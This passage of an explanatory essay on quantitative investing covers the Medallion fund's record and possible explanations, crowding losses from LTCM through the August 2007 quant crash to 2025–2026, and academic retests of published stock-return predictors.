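The Prediction Company, the Santa Fe firm started by physicists, never published its returns, but it did disclose backtests of two of its signals. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008), by company co-founder Doyne Farmer and the economist John Geanakoplos, plots how strongly each signal correlated with stock price moves two weeks later over a 23-year period. The first signal weakened gradually but was still strong enough to trade profitably in 1998. The second appeared in 1983, after a change in market structure, and grew stronger over the next 15 years.

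The firm chose which two signals to show, so they are a small and favourable sample. Still, the first is evidence against the idea that traders remove a pattern as soon as they find it. In *Market force, ecology and evolution* (1998), Farmer had suggested a reason for the delay. A trader needs years of results to be confident that a strategy works, and then more years to gather enough money to move prices. At 25% a year, turning $1 million into $1 billion takes about 30 years. Even a fund that attracts outside money and doubles every year needs ten years.

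### The Medallion fund

The most profitable known example is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker. Simons and another mathematician, James Ax, started Medallion in 1988 with $20 million. Ax had extended the models of Leonard Baum, who helped invent an algorithm for inferring hidden states from a visible sequence. For example, the algorithm can be used to infer from recent prices whether a market is calm or trending.

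In its first two years, Medallion earned 9% after fees in 1988 and lost 4% in 1989, while the S&P 500 gained over 16% and then over 30%, according to Of Dollars and Data. By April 1989 the fund was about 30% below its peak. Ax wanted to keep trading because his models allowed for losses of that size, but Simons insisted on stopping, and Ax left.

Elwyn Berlekamp, a Berkeley mathematician, bought most of Ax's stake in the company that traded for Medallion and spent six months redesigning the system. The new version looked for faint, short-lived patterns that the team called "ghosts", according to the University of California Academic Senate's *Elwyn Berlekamp*. Shorter trades let the team make more bets a year and so learn sooner whether the system worked. Medallion earned 55.9% after fees in 1990. Berlekamp then sold his stake to Simons for six times what he had paid 16 months earlier, according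 to the IEEE Information Theory Society.

In 1993 Simons closed Medallion to new outside money and hired Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who had worked on speech recognition at IBM and would later run Renaissance. By 2005 the firm had bought out the last outside investor. It held the fund near $5 billion from 2002 to 2009 and near $10 billion from 2010 to 2018 by paying out most of the profits. The table averages yearly figures that Gregory Zuckerman published in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?* (Guo and Liu, 2024) reproduces them.

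| Years | Fund size at start of year | Average trading profit a year | Average return before fees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988–1992 | $20 million to $74 million | $17 million | 39% |
| 1993–2001 | $122 million to $3.8 billion | $760 million | 62% |
| 2002–2009 | $5.1 billion to $5.2 billion | $4.2 billion | 81% |
| 2010–2018 | $9.5 billion to $10 billion | $7.1 billion | 72% |

The finance professor Bradford Cornell analyzed the record in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2019). According to LeCompte's summary in *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, Medallion returned an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.2% after fees over the 31 years, with no losing year before fees. The fees eventually reached 5% of assets plus 44% of profits, so a 60% gain left the investor with about 31%. Cornell also found that Medallion tended to do better when the stock market did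 worse. Under a standard risk model, it should therefore have earned less than cash, so its alpha (its return beyond what the model predicts) was even larger than its return above cash.

Cornell calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to almost $400 million before fees, or 63.3% a year. Nobody could have earned that, because Medallion paid out its profits. Guo and Liu point out that at that rate the original $20 million would have become $78 trillion. In their example, a $100 fund earns 50% in each of two years and pays out both profits, so the owner ends up with $200, a growth rate of 41.4% a year. By their method, Medallion's growth rate was 31.8%. That is closer to what an owner could have earned, although it assumes that money earned nothing once it left the fund. The yearly returns better measure how good the trading was.

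### Right 50.75% of the time

Mercer reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades (Whyte, 2020, *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*). By the same arithmetic as for the 51% forecaster, that is an edge of 1.5% of the amount won or lost on each bet. A million independent bets a year at that edge would give a Sharpe ratio of 0.015 × √1,000,000 = 15.

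A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 15 would have a losing month about once in ten thousand years. Medallion had 17 between January 1993 and April 2005, and three losing quarters out of 49. If its returns followed a bell curve, losses that frequent imply a Sharpe ratio of about 3 to 4. (Yearly returns give a lower figure, about 2, partly because spectacular years such as 2008 count as volatility.)

Most of the difference probably comes from bets that were not independent. A computer may buy a stock in 200 small orders, and all 200 make money if the stock rises. Different stocks can also share a risk that the model misses, or the same signal may drive thousands of trades and fail on all of them in the same week. If N bets have an average correlation of ρ with each other, then

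Sharpe ratio = 0.015 × √(N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

For a million bets, even a tiny correlation makes a huge difference.

| Average correlation between bets | Equivalent number of independent bets | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 15 |
| 0.001% | 91,000 | 4.5 |
| 0.01% | 9,900 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.5 |

A Sharpe ratio of 3 to 4 corresponds to between 40,000 and 70,000 independent bets a year. Cornell compared Medallion with an imaginary investor who picked the better of stocks and Treasury bills every month for 372 months. That investor would have turned $100 into $331,288, far less than the figure for Medallion. Borrowing accounts for part of the gap, but the gap also shows how much a fund can earn by using a small edge often enough.

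Mercer's figure is second-hand, and it isn't clear whether it allows for trading costs, which could easily remove such a small edge.

### Competing explanations

Whyte collected several explanations from people who had studied the fund. The finance professor Campbell Harvey credited low trading costs, employees who stay and keep the methods secret, and discipline about size. Zuckerman stressed "ample and cheap leverage" (borrowed money). A hedge fund consultant argued that Medallion was closer to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell all day and earns a small margin on each trade. Ken French, who helped develop the standard models of stock returns, suggested that Renaissance was simply better than everyone else.

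| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| General forecasting skill | Renaissance's other funds also do unusually well |
| Cheap execution | Profits come mainly from frequent trading |
| Leverage | Funds that borrow less earn less, but with similar Sharpe ratios |
| Secrecy | Employees who leave can use what they know to make money elsewhere |
| Market making | Profits rise in turbulent markets, when other investors pay more to trade quickly |
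| Limited capacity | Profits in dollars grow more slowly than the fund |

Leverage explains the size of Medallion's returns better than their consistency. A fund that borrows to hold positions ten times as large multiplies both gains and losses by about ten, so a 6% gain or loss becomes about 60% and the Sharpe ratio barely changes. Zuckerman argued that lenders gave Medallion good terms because its returns were already so steady, so the steadiness needs another explanation.

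A lawsuit provides some direct evidence for secrecy. Two scientists left Renaissance for a rival, Millennium Management, and reportedly made $100 million there. Renaissance sued, and in 2007 Millennium agreed to pay $20 million and dismiss the scientists.

The evidence for market making is also fairly good. Medallion's highest returns before fees were 128% in 2000, 137% in 2007 and 152% in 2008, all turbulent years for markets. But Zuckerman says Medallion held some positions for a week or two, much longer than a typical market maker does. Forecasting and market making also overlap. The pair trader above is forecasting that B will recover while earning a fee for buying when a large investor wants to sell.

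Capacity is harder to judge from Medallion's profits alone. The fund was nearly twice as large in 2010 to 2018 as in 2002 to 2009, but its average annual profit was only about two-thirds higher. It was just 13% higher than the 2007 to 2009 average of $6.3 billion. Those three years were unusually favourable, so the second comparison exaggerates the effect. The owners also kept taking money out of a fund earning 70% a year, which is stronger evidence that capacity was limited. They would hardly have done so if they had thought another $10 billion would earn nearly as much. Capacity matters at other hedge funds too. *Decreasing Returns to Scale has Eroded Hedge Fund Performance Persistence* (Bollen, Joenväärä and Kauppila, 2024) finds that the best funds still tend to stay ahead, but by much less than in earlier data.

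### Renaissance's outside funds

The funds that Renaissance runs for outside investors are the best test of general forecasting skill. In 2005 it launched the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) to beat the S&P 500 by 4 to 6 percentage points a year before fees. It later added the Institutional Diversified Alpha fund (RIDA), which also trades futures and other contracts. These funds gave the firm's researchers several chances to repeat Medallion's success on a larger scale.

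| Period | Medallion | RIEF | RIDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 41% | A loss | — |
| 2016 | 25% or about 36% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| 2018 | 76% before fees, about 40% after | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| 2020, to mid-April | 24% | −7% | −9% |
| 2020, to October | — | About −20% | About −27% |
| 2025, to November | — | 2.3% | — |
| 2026, to October | — | 12.3% | 22.4% |

RIEF lost money in 2009 for the third year in a row, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund rises 41% in 2009, RIEF falls* (2010). The fund had also lost money in August 2007, when many quantitative funds sold similar positions at once.

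The difference was clearest in 2020. Medallion gained 9.9% in March, as stocks plunged, and reportedly finished the year up 76%. Renaissance told clients that its outside funds had too little protection during the crash and then, because the models overcompensated, too much during the rebound. It added that models "trained on historical data" could be expected to behave abnormally in an abnormal year. Medallion presumably learned from historical data too, but a fund that holds positions for days gets new evidence and can adjust much sooner than one that holds them for months.

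RIEF's results have remained uneven. Taub (2025) reported in *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* that the fund gained 12.65% in November 2025 after a bad October, but was still about 15 percentage points behind the S&P 500 for the year. In October 2026 it gained 6% while many other hedge funds lost money, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

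General forecasting skill alone is very unlikely to explain these results, because the outside funds came from the same firm and often did no better than an ordinary hedge fund. Leverage alone cannot explain them either, since borrowing cannot turn a losing strategy into a winning one. The most likely explanation is that Renaissance can forecast over short periods and trades cheaply enough to keep the profit, but can do this only with a limited amount of money.

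The comparison is imperfect, though, because the outside funds hold smaller stocks and keep them longer, as Zuckerman told Institutional Investor (2020). Renaissance's employees also have a strong incentive to use their best short-term ideas in Medallion, which they own. If good short-term trades are scarce, they could reserve them for Medallion without cheating anyone. Zuckerman had seen no evidence of wrongdoing, and noted that regulators had spent two years in the firm's offices.

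### How far to trust the figures

Almost every analysis of Medallion, including Cornell's and Guo and Liu's, uses the yearly figures in Zuckerman's book, so their agreement does not independently confirm those figures. Press reports allow a few checks. With fees of 5% and 44%, the book's 2009 figure implies a return of about 39% after fees, close to the 41% Institutional Investor reported. The book's 2016 figure implies about 36%, but Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives 25%. Reports for 2008 range from 82% to 98%.

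In a July 2026 filing with US regulators, Renaissance stated that independent parties had valued none of Medallion's assets and 99% of RIEF's (Bawa 2026, *Renaissance and Citadel Tell the SEC Their Employee Funds Are Zero Percent*). It also reported gross assets of $61.2 billion for Medallion. Bawa infers that the fund is much larger than the $10 billion usually cited, but gross assets include assets bought with borrowed money, so the two figures may be compatible.

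Still, Medallion's profits are unlikely to have been invented. The fund mostly trades stocks, futures and currencies with public prices, and it has paid out tens of billions of dollars without taking in new outside money that could have funded the payments. In 2021 Simons, Mercer and other Renaissance executives also agreed to pay up to $7 billion in taxes and penalties on past profits, which they would have been unlikely to do if the profits were fake.

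Luck is also a poor explanation. Even with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2, Medallion's average excess return over 31 years would be about 11 standard errors above zero, far more than luck would plausibly produce for the best of a million unskilled funds.

Most other firms have shorter and weaker records, and selection bias is a serious problem in judging them. If 20 funds with no skill trade for four years, there is about a 37% chance that at least one will have an average return at least two standard errors above zero. That fund will easily attract investors and journalists, while most of the others close. No one has a full list of the firms that tried statistical arbitrage, so a new firm can't use Medallion's success to estimate its own chances of making money the same way.

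## 1998 to 2026: losses when many funds hold the same positions

Even a firm with a real edge can lose money when rivals with the same positions have to sell. This problem, called crowding, is the most likely explanation for the heavy losses of quantitative funds (funds that trade on statistical models) in one week of August 2007. Investors have also blamed it for losses in 2025 and 2026.

### How one fund's losses spread

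Quantitative funds end up with similar positions because they use the same price histories and company accounts, read the same academic papers, and often buy the same risk-measurement software. Many of their strategies earn small returns, so they borrow to increase them. Lenders limit the size of a fund's positions relative to its capital, so a fund that loses money has to close some positions or meet a *margin call*, a lender's demand for more cash.

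Suppose ten funds each have $100 million of capital and the same portfolio, with $400 million of shares bought and $400 million sold short. Each fund's *leverage*, the total of its long and short positions divided by its capital, is 8 to 1, the most its lenders allow. One fund loses heavily on mortgages and closes its whole stock portfolio, selling the shares it owns and buying back the ones it shorted. If these $800 million of trades move prices 1% against the other nine funds, each of them loses $8 million. With $92 million of capital left, each can hold only $736 million of positions, so it has to close $64 million. Those trades move prices against the funds again, so they have to close more positions.

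| Round | Positions closed by all funds | Price move against the rest | Loss for each remaining fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $800 million | 1.00% | $8.0 million |
| 2 | $576 million | 0.72% | $5.3 million |
| 3 | $382 million | 0.48% | $3.3 million |
| 4 | $238 million | 0.30% | $2.0 million |
| All later rounds | | | $2.7 million |

Each surviving fund loses about 21% of its capital, and well over half of that comes from the survivors' own selling. If leverage were half as high, at 4 to 1, each would lose only 2.4%. The first fund would have less to sell, and the others would lose less on each price move and have to close less of their positions in response.

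### Long-Term Capital Management

The best-known collapse of this kind was that of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that traded mainly in bonds. Its partners included Robert Merton, the economist behind the default model that KMV used. A typical LTCM trade was to buy one bond, short a nearly identical one that cost slightly more, and wait for the two prices to converge. The gain on each dollar was tiny, so LTCM borrowed heavily. It began 1998 with less than $5 billion of capital and more than $25 of assets for every dollar of capital. Other hedge funds and several banks held many of the same positions.

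On August 17, 1998, Russia defaulted on some of its government bonds. Frightened investors worldwide moved into the safest and most easily traded bonds, which were often the ones the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had shorted. The prices LTCM had bet would converge moved apart, and leveraged funds that had to sell pushed them further apart. LTCM lost $550 million on August 21 and 44% of its investors' capital over the month, according to *An Introduction to Hedge Funds* (2009). In September a group of banks took it over to prevent a disorderly sale.

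LTCM spread its money across many countries and types of trade, and assumed in its risk models that most of these would not lose money together. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed its partners, reported that they had assumed correlations of about 0.3, which was cautious by the standards of recent data, but correlations rose to about 0.7 in the crisis. In a portfolio of many equal positions, that rise would increase volatility by about half. This is too little to explain a 44% loss in a month for a fund that aimed to be about as volatile as the stock market, so the individual trades must also have moved much further than the models allowed for.

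### A strategy for detecting forced sales

In August 2007 the victims were funds that traded ordinary shares and held about as much short as long, so that movements in the whole market should have cancelled out. These funds do not disclose their trades. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy that such a fund might have used. (Both also worked on the credit-card study described earlier, and Lo ran an investment firm of his own.)

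Their strategy, a crude form of statistical arbitrage, buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners. If there are N stocks, the weight on stock i is

weight = −(1/N) × (stock i's return yesterday − average return yesterday)

Suppose three stocks returned 4%, 1% and −2% yesterday, an average of 1%. The weights are −1%, 0 and 1%, so the strategy shorts the first stock, holds none of the second and buys an equal amount of the third. If the first then falls 0.5% and the third rises 0.5%, the strategy makes 1% on the money invested in each side.

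Like pair trading, a strategy of buying yesterday's losers profits when prices recover the day after hurried selling pushed them down. When the selling goes on for several days, those losers fall again and the strategy loses money. An unusual run of losses may therefore be a sign that someone is closing a large portfolio.

Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on several thousand US stocks from 1995 to August 2007, ignoring trading costs. Its returns shrank almost every year. They also calculated how much leverage a fund would have needed in later years to match the strategy's 1998 return with 2-to-1 leverage, the standard limit for ordinary American investors.

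| Year | Average return per day | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 1.38% | — |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 to 1 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 to 1 |
| 2007, to August | 0.13% | 9.0 to 1 |

Nobody could have earned the simulation's 1.38% a day in 1995. It traded 4,781 stocks daily, and most of its profit came from the smallest companies. A small company's shares might close at $10.00 if the day's last customer is selling and at $10.10 if that customer is buying. A share that closes at $10.00 one day and $10.10 the next looks like a losing stock that recovered, although its value hasn't changed. These false profits shrank as the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, especially after US exchanges began quoting prices in cents in 2001.

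Competition probably also played a part. Assets in the two most relevant categories of hedge fund exceeded $160 billion at the start of 2007, and Khandani and Lo argue that managers borrowed more to keep returns at the level their investors expected. The leverage figures are estimates of how much managers would have needed to borrow to do this, not measurements of how much they borrowed.

### The week of August 6, 2007

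The next table shows the simulated returns for that week at leverage of 2 to 1 and then 8 to 1, which is roughly the ratio in the 2006 row above.

| Day | At 2 to 1 | At 8 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday, August 6 | about 0.5% | about 2% |
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | 5.92% | 23.67% |

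The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's 2006 volatility. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row" at the firm's funds. If returns followed a bell curve with the assumed volatility, a 25-standard-deviation day would almost never occur, so such figures are mainly evidence that the risk estimates were wrong. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds, so the simulated loss of 25% is at least realistic.

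At 8 to 1 leverage, the daily returns for the week add up to a loss of 1.7%, but a fund could have got that result only by keeping its positions the same size in dollars throughout. By Thursday night it would have lost about a quarter of its capital, and its leverage would have risen to almost 11 to 1 when lenders were most nervous. A fund that adjusted its positions each day to stay at 8 to 1 would have lost about 5.5% for the week. One that closed everything on Thursday night would have lost about 24%.

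### The case for a forced sale

Khandani and Lo hypothesize that one or more large market-neutral stock portfolios were sold off quickly on August 7 and 8, 2007. The seller was probably a fund or bank trading desk that also held mortgage investments. Mortgages were losing value and hard to sell, so a manager who needed cash would have sold shares instead. The price moves then pushed other funds into cutting their positions, which caused more losses on August 8 and 9.

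Several facts fit this account. The S&P 500 rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so investors were not fleeing stocks in general. Some of the worst losses were in mid-sized companies, where a large fund would be most likely to run this kind of strategy because the biggest companies offered too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade. The timing also fits, since funds take several days after a month ends to value their holdings and would just have been learning the size of their July losses. The best evidence is Friday's rebound because, as in the pair trade, prices should recover after a hurried sale but not after bad news about the companies.

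The same strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when LTCM was collapsing. By 2007 more money was invested in such strategies, and funds probably had more leverage. More firms also traded both bonds and stocks, so losses in one market could more easily cause sales in the other.

The funds' estimates of risk failed because they relied on past volatility, which left out the effect of the funds' own selling. The losses do not show that the funds' forecasts had also stopped working. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy that buys companies with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even ones. If one large fund following it had to sell, every other fund following it would lose money, whether or not the numbers predicted returns.

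The hypothesis is still an inference. Khandani and Lo had no records from the funds or their lenders, did not identify a seller, and told readers to be sceptical. They added that some people in the industry already knew what had happened but were not free to say.

Their follow-up, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), used records of individual transactions to revise the earlier account. It dated a brief first sale to the morning of August 1 and a larger one to August 6, from the market open until 1 p.m., a day earlier than the original paper had suggested. Market makers seem to have pulled back starting on August 8, which would have made the later losses worse. Khandani and Lo also simulated portfolios based on five common ways of valuing stocks, and found signs that funds closed such positions from July until the end of the year. These results make a forced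 sale more plausible, but they too come from simulated portfolios.

### From 2020 to summer 2025

Quantitative funds can also lose money when other kinds of investors sell. *Quant Bust 2020* (2020) blames their losses in the pandemic crash on ordinary investors selling shares they owned. Funds that bet on prices recovering bought as shares fell, and bought more when prices didn't recover. Eventually their losses exceeded their risk limits and they had to sell too.

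The losses of summer 2025 came more slowly, and no forced seller was identified. Quantitative stock funds lost roughly 4% on average in June and July, according to Goldman Sachs, as many of the shares they had shorted rose week after week.

Axios' *AI is making hedge funds unable to hedge* (2025) reported that by that October, the returns of hedge funds of all kinds had a correlation of 0.955 with the S&P 500 over the previous 12 months, higher than 99% of earlier readings. Axios took this as a sign that funds were crowding into similar trades, and attributed it to the market's dependence on a few AI companies. But funds can also become this closely tied to the market without copying each other, if each owns a lot of the same rising stocks.

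### June to October 2026

In 2026 many of the crowded positions were in AI companies and other shares that had recently risen fast. Quantitative funds that hold both long and short positions lost 3.6% between June 22 and July 8, their largest decline since August 2025, according to Goldman Sachs data reported by the Chinese site Wallstreetcn (Bao Yilong, *动量崩塌、韩股巨震，量化基金面临2025年8月以来最惨回撤！*). This cut their gain for the year from 14.4% to 10.8%. Human stock pickers had already sold some of their AI shares and lost only 2.2%. Most of the quantitative funds' losses came from shares they had shorted. Many funds buying back the same shares at once would cause such losses, but so would investors moving their money from AI into neglected companies.

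The most striking losses were in China. Each of the nine listed products from High-Flyer, the fund manager behind the AI company DeepSeek, lost more than 20% in July, and the worst lost 22.15%, the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported (Li Na, 2026, *7月量化私募大回撤，幻方多只产品年内收益转负！*). By the end of the month, eight were down for the year. Fund managers blamed crowded trades, among other things. One argued that the size of funds' technology holdings was only part of the problem, because *momentum*, the strategy of buying recent winners, had also become several times more volatile.

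The three High-Flyer products that Li names all refer to the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized Chinese companies, so part of the loss probably came from the market falling. That part can be large. Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) reported that six kinds of Chinese quantitative fund without short positions each lost more than 10% in October, but trailed their indexes by at most 4.4 percentage points. More than half of each loss therefore came from the index. Chinese market-neutral funds, which try to remove the market's effect, lost 3% to 5%.

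Some Chinese investors accused quantitative funds of causing July's market fall by dumping shares. In *Quant funds blamed for China’s market decline. Data suggests they softened fall*, Wu (2026) reported industry data showing that several large quantitative funds were net buyers on some of the market's worst days. A fund manager explained that such funds usually try to keep their total holdings constant, so they buy when prices fall.

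This is decent evidence against the claim that the funds drove the whole market down, although it comes from a committee of their own trade association and covers only some funds and some days. It is much weaker evidence against crowding, because a fund can be a net buyer while selling the same technology shares as its rivals. The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated always bought and shorted equal amounts, and it still lost heavily in 2007.

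Losses were more widespread in October. An index of market-neutral stock funds fell 2.48%, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost only 0.87%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* (2026). Goldman Sachs found that on three days in 2026, stock pickers, quantitative funds and multi-strategy funds had all lost more than 0.8%, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). There had been no such days between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2025.

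Funds responded by reducing their leverage at the fastest pace since March. Some had made money. D. E. Shaw's Composite fund gained 0.7% in October and Quantedge, another quantitative manager, gained 7.2%, while a fund focused on AI companies lost 33%, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* (2026).

These losses were much milder than those of August 2007, and their cause is less clear. In October, investors had begun to doubt how profitable AI companies would be. If those doubts were justified, the shares fell because they had been overpriced, and funds lost money on a shared mistake. Forced selling may have made the falls worse, but without a rebound like the one in 2007, it is hard to tell by how much.

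### Whether AI funds move together

As more funds use AI, their positions might become more alike. Wong (2025), in a presentation at the European Central Bank, described the worry that many managers using similar models would get the signal to sell at the same time. Meng and Chen (2026) built a mathematical model in which AI investors learn from the same data, make correlated forecasts and so destroy the profits they seek. Their evidence that funds' returns converge comes from simulated funds.

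Real funds have not behaved this way so far, according to *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026), which classified 7,896 US hedge funds by whether their descriptions explicitly mentioned using AI to make forecasts and trading signals. Between 2005 and 2024, the correlation between pairs of AI funds averaged 0.021, against 0.124 for pairs of other funds with the same type of strategy, according to an NBER summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). By the formula used earlier for Medallion's bets, 100 equally volatile AI funds would spread risk about as well as 32 independent funds, and 100 of the others about as well as 8.

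This finding is uncertain because the August 2025 version of the same paper reported the opposite, that AI funds moved together more than other funds. So the result probably depends heavily on how the researchers classify funds or measure co-movement. Secretive firms may also use AI without saying so in their descriptions, which would put them in the wrong group.

Even if the new figure is right, it describes a small group of funds in mostly normal times. AI funds managed only about $12 billion in 2024, and the data end before the losses of 2025 and 2026. LTCM's trades also had low correlations until August 1998. Monthly returns can also hide a crisis that lasts for days. The strategy that Khandani and Lo simulated, with 2-to-1 leverage, lost 6.85% in three days of August 2007 but only 0.43% over the week.

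## 2008 to 2023: testing the published predictors again

Quantitative funds took many of their strategies from academic journals, which by 2008 had reported dozens of variables that seemed to predict stock returns. Over the next fifteen years, several teams of economists tested those predictors again. They mostly agreed that a predictor works less well after its discovery, but disagreed about how many of the discoveries had been real.

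### Predicting the whole market

Some of these variables forecast the *equity premium*, the excess return on the whole stock market. The usual model is

equity premium(t) = γ₀ + γ₁ × x(t − 1) + error

where x(t − 1) is last year's value of the predictor, such as dividends as a percentage of share prices. If γ₀ is −2%, γ₁ is 2 and last year's dividends were 3% of prices, the forecast is −2% + 2 × 3% = 4%.

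*A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2008) applied the same walk-forward test to the best-known predictors, using US data up to 2005. The benchmark was the historical average premium. The table gives the yearly results for five predictors.

| Predictor | R² on the data used to fit it | Out-of-sample R² | Out-of-sample R², 1976–2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
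| Dividends ÷ share prices | 0.5% | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Earnings ÷ share prices | 1.1% | −1.8% | −6.0% |
| Companies' book value ÷ market value | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Investment ÷ capital in the whole economy | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| New shares ÷ all new shares and debt | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |

Welch and Goyal fitted 17 models to the full yearly data, and 12 were not statistically significant even in-sample. Only one, which used the share of new financing that companies raised by selling stock, beat the historical average out of sample by a significant margin. Its success came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975, when many of the predictors did unusually well. None of them beat the average after 1975.

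A model that used all the predictors at once fitted the past best and forecast the worst. Its R² was 13.8% in-sample and −139% out of sample, so its squared errors were more than twice those of the historical average. (The machine-learning methods that researchers later used to combine many predictors are designed to limit this kind of overfitting.)

One popular predictor depended on look-ahead error. It measures whether households are spending more or less than usual, given their wealth and income. The predictor had an out-of-sample R² of 16.8% when Welch and Goyal estimated the usual level of spending from all the data from 1945 to 2005, but −4.3% when they used only the data available at the time of each forecast.

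Defenders of the predictors objected that out-of-sample tests are too harsh, because even a real predictor can fail if the first forecasts rely on only a few years of data. Welch and Goyal replied that the earliest forecasts should then have been the worst, but most predictors did well early and badly later. They also simulated data with a stable link between book values and returns. When the link was significant in-sample, their out-of-sample test detected it about two-thirds of the time.

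The economist John Cochrane defended the dividend ratio on theoretical grounds. If prices are high relative to dividends, either dividends will grow quickly or returns will be low, unless prices keep rising relative to dividends forever. The ratio has been poor at predicting dividend growth, so it should predict returns. Even if he is right, the low returns may not come for years. In Welch and Goyal's monthly tests, the dividend ratio predicted negative premiums from January 1992 on, and an investor who acted on that would have missed most of the 1990s boom.

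### Campbell and Thompson's reply

Campbell and Thompson argued that no sensible investor would use these regressions without checking the output. In the early 1930s, for example, earnings were very high relative to share prices, which should have predicted high returns. But the regression had estimated a negative coefficient from the few decades of data available, so it forecast a negative premium. Campbell and Thompson therefore added two rules. The investor sets a coefficient to zero if its sign contradicts theory, and sets the forecast premium to zero if it is negative. The rules almost always improved the forecasts, and several predictors then beat the historical average.

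They got better results still by taking the coefficients from theory instead of estimating them. Suppose companies pay out a fixed share of their earnings as dividends and reinvest the rest. Then

expected return = payout share × (earnings ÷ price) + (1 − payout share) × return on reinvested earnings

If companies earn 6% of their share price, pay out half and earn 8% on what they reinvest, the expected return after inflation is 3% + 4% = 7%. Subtracting a riskless return of 2% after inflation leaves a premium of 5%. The monthly out-of-sample R² of forecasts based on such ratios ranged from −0.66% to 0.32% when the coefficients came from unrestricted regressions, and from 0.24% to 0.97% when they came from theory. Campbell and Thompson pointed out that even a false assumption can improve a forecast if it reduces estimation error by more than it adds bias.

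Welch and Goyal accepted that an investor could reasonably apply the two rules, but were not persuaded that the predictors were worth using. Even with the rules, many predictors produced losses for the investor, and some of the gains came from simply owning more stocks. A strategy based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates held the maximum of 150% in stocks in 59% of months, which accounted for about half of its benefit. Another predictor, the three components of the household-spending measure, added 0.06% a month if the investor had the figures immediately. But the government publishes them one to two months later, and a one-month delay turned the gain into a loss of 0.12%.

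Campbell and Thompson have the better case when the coefficients on valuation ratios come from theory. Monthly forecasts based on company earnings beat the historical average even from 1980 to 2005, the hardest period. However, Campbell and Thompson chose their restrictions after that period ended, so an investor in 1980 might have chosen different ones.

### Predictors published later

In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 newer predictors and the original 17 on data through 2021. More than a third of the newer ones were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A few still did reasonably well.

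In a 2021 draft, the three researchers could confirm the original findings of all but two of the 26 papers when they used the same years of data, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*. Careless original research was therefore not the main reason the predictors later failed. With data to 2020, only five of the 46 predictors remained significant, and none of the five significantly beat simply holding stocks. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three of 46 useless predictors would appear significant by luck.

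The most impressive surviving predictor was a measure of how aggressively companies report their profits. It had a yearly out-of-sample R² of 16.7%, according to Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*. But most of its success came from predicting the fall in stocks from 2000 to 2002, much as the older predictors had depended on the oil shock. Market crashes are so rare that a single one can change whether a predictor appears to work. Investment relative to capital was also among the five, although it had failed from 1975 to 1998.

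### What happens after publication

A larger body of research is about predicting which individual stocks will do better than others. To test a predictor, a researcher might rank all stocks every month by how fast each company has been expanding, for example, then buy the fifth that should do best and short the fifth that should do worst. The predictor's return is the difference between the two groups' returns.

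McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, retested 97 predictors from 80 studies. On average, a study's data ended 56 months before its publication, and this gap allowed them to separate the effect of overfitting from the effect of traders reading the paper. Returns inflated by overfitting should fall as soon as the original data end, but most traders cannot copy a strategy until they learn about it.

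| If the original return came only from | Between the end of the data and publication | After publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitting | It disappears | It stays at zero |
| A reward for risk | It does not change | It does not change |
| Mispricing that traders then correct | It does not change | It shrinks or disappears |
| **Actual average return** | **26% lower than in the original data** | **58% lower than in the original data** |

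These percentages come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier average:

return(i, t) = α(i) + β₁ × (1 if month t is after the data end but before publication, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 if month t is after publication, otherwise 0) + error

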